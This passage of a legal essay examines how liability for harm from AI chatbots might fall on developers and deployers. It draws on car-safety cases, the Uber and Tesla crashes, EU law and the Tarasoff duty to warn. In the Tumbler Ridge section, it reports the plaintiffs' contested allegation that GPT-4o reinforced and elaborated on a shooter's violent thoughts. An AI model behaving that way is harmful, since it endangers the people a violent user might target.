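New Jersey puts more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. In the state Supreme Court's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972), an 18-year-old crushed his hand in a punch press that had no device to keep hands out. Manufacturers customarily left such devices to the buyer, but the plaintiff's expert testified that buyers almost never installed them.

The court let the claim go to a jury. According to the passage quoted by Casebriefs, the court thought safety devices too important to leave to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser", and gave the manufacturer the duty to install them where feasible. The jury could infer a defect unless a safety device would have made the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

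This is probably a plaintiff's best argument against a developer that ships a loose default. The developer might reply that no single level suits every customer. The expert in *Bexiga* accepted a similar point about guardrails, which would get in the way when the press was punching holes in a long pipe. The expert did not accept it about a pair of push buttons that kept both of the operator's hands occupied. A strict filter that nobody could loosen would be like a fixed guardrail and make the model useless to a crime novelist. If the filter is strict by default but customers can loosen it, the novelist's publisher can do so, and the tutoring company is protected without doing anything.

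Turning on a filter is also much easier than fitting a guard to a press, but that helps the developer less if customers rarely do it. The developer can count how many customers ever change the default, and a plaintiff should ask for that number in discovery.

None of this excuses the tutoring company. It knew its users were children, and a vendor's default is only weak evidence that a setting was reasonable. The FTC similarly held Rite Aid responsible for how it used face-matching software bought from other companies.

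The developer's share of responsibility should depend on what it knew. If the tutoring company described its product when it signed up, the developer could foresee that children would use the model with the filters off. The developer could not rely on *Robinson*, because nobody had altered anything. If the tutoring company had claimed to be writing software for accountants, the developer would have a much better defence.

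### What a contract can move

Developers and deployers usually divide these risks in advance. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, and a liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. Suppose the tutoring company agreed to indemnify the developer, and the child's family later wins $2 million from the developer. The developer must pay the family and can then demand the money from the tutoring company. If the tutoring company is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss.

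The contract does not reduce what the family can claim, because the family never agreed to it. In a related product liability case, *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), a Chrysler crossed the centre line and hit an oncoming car. The New York Court of Appeals held that the manufacturer of a defective product can be liable to an innocent bystander without proof of negligence. A warranty cannot always limit claims by a manufacturer's own customers, either. New Jersey Courts say that *Henningsen*, an earlier case about a car, ended manufacturers' reliance on tightly worded warranties to shield themselves against consumers.

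A usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, works similarly. If the policy bans services for children, the developer can close the tutoring company's account or sue it for breach of contract. If the family sues the developer, the developer can use the ban only as evidence that it didn't intend the use, and the family's lawyer will ask what the developer did to enforce it.

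Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by Dean Ball, would give contracts a bigger role. It proposes that AI systems negotiate the terms for each commercial use, so that a developer might accept most of the risk for a florist and much less for a hospital. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. A commenter objected that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract.

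Ball anticipated part of this, since his contracts could include compensation for third parties. But the companies would then decide how much to pay an injured person who had no say in the amount. That person would lose her right to sue only if a legislature took it away, and legislators would have to decide whether the promised compensation was good enough.

### The European answer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The directive applies, through member states' national laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026.

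Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it does not, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard or increase the risk.

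Choosing a lower level that the developer offers would rarely meet this test, because the developer should have assessed the risks of each level it offers. Retraining the model to remove its refusals probably would meet it. The result is similar to the difference between *Lopez* and *Robinson*, except that what the manufacturer foresaw matters under the directive and is irrelevant under *Robinson*.

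The tutoring company would probably count as a manufacturer anyway, because it sells the homework helper under its own name. The developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it would have a defence if the defect came from the way the tutoring company designed the whole product. If both were liable, the family could claim the full amount from either, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owed them.

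A shop that only runs face-matching software on its customers is not a manufacturer, so someone it wrongly accuses would have to rely mainly on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements for high-risk systems on the "provider", which is usually the developer. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of one that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. If the tutoring company turned a general chatbot into a tool for grading pupils in schools, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

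Under the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial only if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system's compliance, and if it affects that compliance or changes the system's purpose. Choosing a setting the provider offers should therefore not normally count as a substantial modification. The original provider must give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A usage policy can therefore have a legal effect that it lacks in an American injury case. However, Article 25 concerns regulatory duties and does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages.

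### A federal bill on deployers

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use.

Under this approach, a company that retrained a model to remove its refusals would be responsible for the result. The tutoring company might not be, because it changed nothing and any misuse was careless rather than intentional. The family would then have to sue the tutoring company for negligence under state law. That seems a significant gap, since leaving an unsuitable default in place is probably one of the most common mistakes deployers make.

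Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin did not seek re-election, so another senator would have to join Hawley to reintroduce it.

### Should liability sit upstream or downstream?

Scholars disagree about which company should bear these losses when legislators are free to choose. Herbosch argues that legislators should consider how much control each party had, including the victim. He contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without her knowledge. An adult who turns off the filter in her own account is more like the driver, and a ten-year-old using an AI homework helper is more like the patient.

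Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer responsible for it. But he is wary of making AI companies pay for everything. Some systems benefit many people who never pay for them, and he sees this as one of the few features of AI that call for adjusting the law. A developer that must pay for all of a system's harms but earns only a small part of its benefits may decide not to offer it.

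In *Whodunit?* (2026), Pearson proposes moving more liability upstream by protecting end users from negligence claims. He imagines a grandparent whose blog repeats a scandalous story that an AI system invented. The grandparent would be liable only for acting intentionally or recklessly. Pearson expects this protection to encourage AI companies to look for careless uses and filter them out.

This seems fair to the blogger, who knows little about how the system works and has no filter to adjust. Extending the same protection to a business that deploys AI would be a mistake. The tutoring company chose its audience, had access to the settings, and could have tested them before any child used the product. If it were liable only for recklessness, it would have an incentive not to look at the settings at all.

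## How do courts and juries treat deliberate engineering tradeoffs?

Even under ordinary negligence, the tutoring company might hesitate to examine its settings. If it tests two filter levels and writes down why it chose the looser one, the family of an injured child may later show that note to a jury. The note could help prove that the company took care, but jurors could also take it as a sign that the company knew some children would get hurt and went ahead anyway. Car makers have faced this problem since the 1970s, and much of the evidence about how jurors react comes from their cases.

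A jury that thinks a company knowingly accepted a danger may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others rather than to compensate the victim.

### Ford and the Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 as a car that would weigh at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. Its styling required the fuel tank to sit behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank tore open and leaked. Modified cars passed similar tests, and each fix cost about $2 to $10 per car.

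In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely and permanently disfigured. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages.

California law allowed punitive damages only for "malice", which Ford argued meant an intent to injure someone. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), holding that it was enough for a company to know its conduct would probably have dangerous consequences and deliberately fail to avoid them. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior management knew about the Pinto's weak fuel tank and the cheap fixes, and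 went ahead to save money. The court found evidence of "a cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

Ford also objected that the judge had told the jury to consider whether Ford disregarded the "possible" results of its conduct. A safer design is almost always possible, so under that wording nearly any design decision could count as malice. The court agreed that the test should refer to probable injury, but it did not think the wording had misled this jury, which had also heard that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. Because every filter misses something, deployers can similarly argue that knowing a miss is possible should not be enough for punitive damages.

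The trial judge found $125 million excessive and ordered a new trial on punitive damages unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million. The Court of Appeal upheld both the finding of malice and the reduction. It reasoned that without punitive damages, a manufacturer might find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix the defect.

Punitive damages are harder to win and keep today. California now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, a standard the court refused to apply in Ford's case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages.

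### What the Pinto memo says

The document most people associate with the Pinto is a Ford memorandum that assigns a dollar value to burn deaths. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces its figures.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
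| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures, the change would have cost almost three times what it saved. But the memo does not record a decision to accept burn deaths in the Pinto, because its heading refers to fuel leaks in rollovers, and the Pinto's problem was rear-end crashes. The legal blog Overlawyered, summarising a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, adds that the memo concerned American cars in general. According to *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), Ford wrote it because it expected a new federal safety regulation.

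Viscusi writes that lawyers nevertheless used the famous memo in court to portray Ford as callous. The Court of Appeal's account of what management knew relies on another document, exhibit 125, a report by Ford engineers on the cost of a proposed fuel-system standard and the savings from delaying even minimal fixes. Management discussed the report at a meeting in April 1971. The report seems worse for Ford than the memo because it referred to crash tests of Ford's own vehicles and management then put off the fixes.

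The memo's arithmetic is seriously flawed because Ford based its $200,000 per death on typical court awards to bereaved families, which mostly cover the dead person's lost income. Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argues that companies should instead use the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people want in return for accepting a small risk of death. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death, the figure the US Department of Transportation was using when Viscusi wrote.

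With Ford's other numbers unchanged, the modification would have been worth its cost if Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000. A deployer makes the same mistake with its threshold if it sets the loss from a missed danger at what it expects to pay in settlements, and it will choose too loose a filter as a result.

### General Motors and the Malibu

General Motors (GM) had a similar document. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey calculated that preventing deaths from fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, again valuing each death at $200,000. He warned that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively".

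The memo came up at a Los Angeles trial in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned Anderson, her four children and a family friend. Their lawyers argued that GM could have eliminated the risk by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

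Viscusi thinks GM's numbers were too small. Using a value of $7 million per death, he estimates the benefit of preventing these fires at $77 per car, so a sound analysis would have supported moving the tank.

Viscusi describes several other verdicts in which a company's own analysis hurt it, but many of the largest awards did not last.

| Case | What the company had decided | Jury's punitive award | What happened next |
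|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw v. Ford* | To delay fuel-tank fixes | $125 million | The trial judge cut it to $3.5 million |
| *Ford v. Stubblefield* | To delay fuel-system changes in order to save money | $8 million | A Georgia appeals court upheld it |
| *GM v. Moseley* | To keep fuel tanks on the sides of its pickups | $101 million | A Georgia appeals court ordered a new trial |
| *Jimenez v. Chrysler* | To keep a door latch when a better one cost 50 cents more | $250 million | A federal appeals court overturned it |
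| Anderson's case against GM | To keep the Malibu's tank near the bumper | $4.8 billion | The trial judge cut it to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled |

### Testing the effect on jurors

These verdicts don't show how much the analyses mattered, because the jurors also heard about terrible injuries and designs that may have been careless. Viscusi tried to isolate the analyses' effect with two experiments on almost 700 people eligible for jury service.

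Each participant read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, but it kept the old design. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants received standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any and, if so, how much.

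| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer's analysis that the company said it never used | 89% | $3 million |
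| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety elsewhere | 76% | $1 million |

The third result concerns a company that used the government's own method. The change failed the test because it cost $4 million per life saved. The mock jurors still chose a median award ten times as high as for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

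The last version included an explanation that similar studies had led to door reinforcements and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This brought the median award back down to $1 million. But the follow-up experiment had only about 100 people per version, so the fall from 85% to 76% could be due to chance.

Viscusi (2002) also reports that mock jurors seemed unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages. Judges may do better. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

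### Is it safer to write nothing down?

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi argues that liability should depend on whether the company struck the right balance, and that the analysis itself should not count as reckless. In his 2015 article, he proposes legal protection for analyses that follow federal methods and use the Department of Transportation's value of life. The company could show such an analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately.

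This seems too generous, because the company would choose the estimates that went into the analysis and could withhold the analysis when it didn't help. The federal value of life also doesn't measure the cost of a false alarm.

The psychologist and legal scholar MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's finding was unsurprising after the controversy over Ford and its eleven-dollar fix. Many participants had presumably heard that story, so they may have been reacting partly to Ford's conduct. They also answered a questionnaire alone, without lawyers, witnesses or a discussion with other jurors. Real trials might weaken or strengthen the effect.

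The known cases are also a biased sample. When a company fixes a defect because of a memo, the accident is prevented and nobody sues. Tables of punitive awards likewise leave out cases that a plaintiff's lawyer dropped because of a memo.

The experiments give companies little reason to avoid analysis. When the company had done none, 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. A written analysis seems mainly to have raised the amount they awarded, and a good explanation removed that increase in the median award.

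In 2014, GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches that it linked at the time to thirteen deaths. Investigators described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but knew that nothing would be. Viscusi found no sign that GM had compared the costs and risks of the switch. Valuing the thirteen deaths at $9.1 million each gives $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million recall cost he cites, so even a simple analysis would have favoured fixing the switch. He blames the earlier verdicts for the apparent lack of analysis, which is plausible but hard to prove.

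A deployer is therefore probably safer with a written comparison of its settings, provided that it weighs harm to some users against harm to others. The analyses that angered jurors weighed deaths against the company's costs. Jurors may more easily accept a note explaining that a stricter self-harm filter would turn away people who need help. If the real reason for the loose setting was that refusals reduced subscriptions, writing it down will rightly hurt the company.

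### When either setting injures someone

An airbag fires when its control unit measures deceleration above a set threshold. Too low a threshold can cause the bag to injure people in minor collisions that would otherwise have left them unhurt, while too high a threshold may keep it from firing in a fatal crash.

In *Quintana-Ruiz v. Hyundai Motor Corp.* (First Circuit, 2002), an airbag injured a driver in a low-speed collision, and a jury found the design defective. The appeals court reversed. Puerto Rico follows *Barker* in putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and Hyundai had met that burden with expert evidence that the plaintiff did not contradict. Her injury did not show that a different design would have left drivers safer overall.

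*Pruitt v. General Motors Corp.* (1999), a California appeals case, involved another low-impact accident. The plaintiff wanted to use the consumer-expectations test, but the court refused because most people have no everyday experience of how airbags deploy. The jury therefore weighed risks against benefits and found for GM.

Both courts considered everyone the design affected. Jurors may find this difficult, because only one of those people is in the courtroom. In a case about a passenger who was injured when someone pressed an escalator's emergency stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the plaintiff "presents himself as a person, not a probability". Jurors don't see the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. A deployer can partly correct for this with evidence about the users whom a stricter setting would harm.

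### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

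| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detected her as an unknown object, which the system assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
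| 1.2 | It recognised a bicycle in the car's path and an emergency, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

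Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

A second setting limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car could not avoid a crash within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

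Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under its existing limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. A plaintiff who blamed only the delay, the best-known setting, might therefore have struggled to prove causation.

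The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's original sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

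Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to cover these gaps. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

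The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Unlike Ford, Uber seems to have got into trouble by not analysing its tradeoff enough. It was sensible to want a delay to avoid false alarms, but a system that waits for a human needs that person to be paying attention, and people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it. A chatbot company that limits automatic blocking because staff will review alerts depends on its staff in much the same way.

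Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no civil court ruled on the delay.

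If the case had gone to trial, the family could not have shown the jury the NTSB's report, because federal law bars the use of any part of such a report in a suit for damages over the accident. Plaintiffs can still obtain a company's data and question its engineers, and they can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports, which do not give a probable cause.

### Tesla's Autopilot verdict

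In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and Tesla, whose driver-assistance system, Autopilot, he was using. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

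The plaintiffs challenged two design settings. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system, and the plaintiffs argued that its checks on driver attention were too weak. They also argued that Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot", encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control.

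In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed but not the punitive award. This may be the most worrying part of the verdict for a company whose defence relies on blaming an inattentive user.

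Tesla appealed. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply Florida's statutory cap. Applying the cap to Tesla's $43 million share would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million.

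### Tightening a setting after an accident

Uber removed the one-second delay after the Tempe crash. It also kept Volvo's braking active by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands took priority. A plaintiff would want a jury to hear about these changes.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court.

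The plaintiff can still use the change to contradict a witness. If the defendant disputes feasibility or its control over the cause of the injury, the plaintiff can also use the change to prove the disputed point. If an Uber engineer had testified that the car could not work without the delay, the family could have responded that Uber was testing without it by December 2018 and reported no increase in false alarms. Uber might have answered that those tests ran at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

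The control exception could matter in disputes between developers and deployers. For example, if a developer claims that only its customers could have changed the filter, the plaintiff may be able to introduce evidence that the developer tightened it for every customer a month after the accident.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury, so it is less useful to companies that constantly update their software. If a chatbot company tightens its filter for teenagers in March, an adult harmed in April can use that change as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Most federal courts also don't apply the rule to changes made by someone other than the defendant, so a plaintiff may be able to use a vendor's new, stricter default against the deployer.

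California has a similar rule for negligence. The court in *Ault* refused to extend it to strict liability because it doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to claims under California law, so a plaintiff with a strict liability claim may prefer a state court.

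The ChatGPT cases are in state court. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the families will lose their strict liability claims and the benefit of *Ault*. If both strict liability and negligence claims go to trial, the judge can tell jurors to consider OpenAI's later parental controls when deciding whether the design was defective, but to ignore them when deciding whether the company was negligent. Probably few jurors could follow that instruction.

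## Must a company act on danger that its own system has flagged?

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. This alert needs its own threshold. A company that flags dangerous messages also has to decide how serious a case must be before a person reads it, the company closes the account, or someone calls a parent or the police.

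Companies tend to set the threshold for calling the police very high, because a mistake can send armed officers to an innocent person's home. But by the time staff consider calling the police, they may know that a particular user is talking about killing people. If the company does nothing and the user kills someone, the victim's family can sue the company, but they must first overcome an old rule that people generally have no duty to protect strangers.

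### The rule and its exceptions

Under American law, a passer-by who overhears two men planning a robbery does not have to tell anyone. The ordinary duty of care covers risks that a person's own conduct creates, and courts are reluctant to hold people liable for someone else's crime. Three exceptions could matter to AI companies.

A duty to act can arise from a special relationship, either with the potential victim or with the dangerous person. Schools have such a relationship with their pupils, and prisons with their inmates.

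A duty can also arise from an undertaking. Someone who volunteers to protect others must do so carefully if carelessness would increase the danger or if people rely on the protection. For example, if a railway has long kept a watchman at a crossing, drivers may take his absence as a sign that no train is coming. This exception seems unlikely to help most shooting victims, even though AI companies chose to monitor their users for violence. Failed monitoring usually leaves a stranger no worse off than no monitoring, and few victims will have known about the monitoring, let alone relied on it.

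Finally, the ordinary duty of care applies if the company's own conduct helped create the risk, so plaintiffs prefer to argue that a chatbot helped plan an attack, not only that the company failed to report it. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (Ninth Circuit, 2019), a man died from drugs he bought from a dealer he had met through a social website, which had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies. The court upheld the dismissal, partly because these features treated all content alike and did not create the risk. A chatbot that writes advice about a gun for one particular user does considerably more than recommend groups and send notifications.

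### Tarasoff

The best-known case about a special relationship is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go when he promised to avoid her. Nobody warned her or her parents before he killed her about two months later.

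The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court ruled at the pleading stage, so it did not decide whether the therapists in the case had been careless. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect and another 17 that allow them to disclose a threat.

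The victim in *Tarasoff* was easy to identify. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he killed a child within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat was not aimed at an identifiable person. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington State's Supreme Court let a claim go forward against a psychiatrist whose patient had killed people he had not named as targets. If a chatbot user described a mass shooting without naming a place and then carried one out, the victims' claim would probably fail under *Thompson* but might succeed under *Volk*.

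### Should the duty extend to AI companies?

Lior argues for a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty, which would apply when a company's classifiers have flagged a user as dangerous. The original duty rested on a therapist's special knowledge about a dangerous person for whom the therapist had some responsibility, and an AI company may have similar knowledge. Therapists must break a professional confidence to warn someone, whereas chatbot companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality. The duty would also let a court decide the case as ordinary negligence, without settling whether a chatbot is a product or why the model wrote a particular answer.

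One objection is that even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and the moderators who read flagged chats may have less training. Therapists also get to know a limited number of patients, while an AI company has millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or say things they don't mean. A broad duty could lead companies to read more private conversations and pass more of them to governments. And chatbot users often name no target, so the company may not know whom to warn.

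The argument from weak confidentiality is less convincing than the rest of Lior's case. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and the law's failure to protect those conversations is a poor reason to disclose more of them. The comparison with therapists seems strongest once a trained reviewer has read the conversations and concluded that the user is dangerous, because the company has then made the same kind of judgment as Poddar's therapists. A high classifier score is much weaker evidence of danger.

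California courts would still require more than a foreseeable danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who claims a defendant should have protected them from a third party must first show a special relationship or another recognised source of duty. If the plaintiff shows this, the court then considers whether policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants, should limit the duty. No appeals court seems to have decided whether a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users.

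### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

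*Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describe the plaintiffs' allegations and the company's response.

| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | It banned the account over concerning use | Its automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" |
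| Review | The content did not meet its threshold for telling the police | Its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
| Decision | Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had no part in it, and public relations did not affect it | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Sam Altman ratified the decision |
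| Second account | It learned of this account only after the shooting | It failed to act when she opened a new account and carried on |
| The chatbot | It has a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools for violence | GPT-4o reinforced and elaborated on her violent thoughts |

OpenAI has therefore admitted the ban, the decision not to call the police and the existence of the second account. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that executives overruled safety staff. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but lack direct proof. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false", but in the remarks Bond quotes he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

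That recommendation probably matters more to the negligence claim than who rejected it, because the company can hardly argue that violence was unforeseeable if trained staff had concluded that she was a credible threat. Who overruled the staff, and why, would matter more for punitive damages, as it did when Ford's management delayed fixing the Pinto.

In April 2026, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Since the shooting, OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, though evidence rules limit how plaintiffs can use safety measures adopted after the harm.

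The first suit over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting came in March 2026. Seven more followed in April in a federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product and aiding the shooting. On September 2, another thirty people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation.

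British Columbia filed its own suit in California on September 21. It alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, the company asked a British Columbia court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

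### Where should the trial be?

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says a California court cannot compel testimony from police officers, mental-health providers and school officials in the province. Its motions also mention the province's gun regulation, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Judging by the witnesses it wants, OpenAI might contest causation by arguing that others also knew the shooter was in trouble or that a call to the RCMP would not have stopped her. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions by early December 2026.

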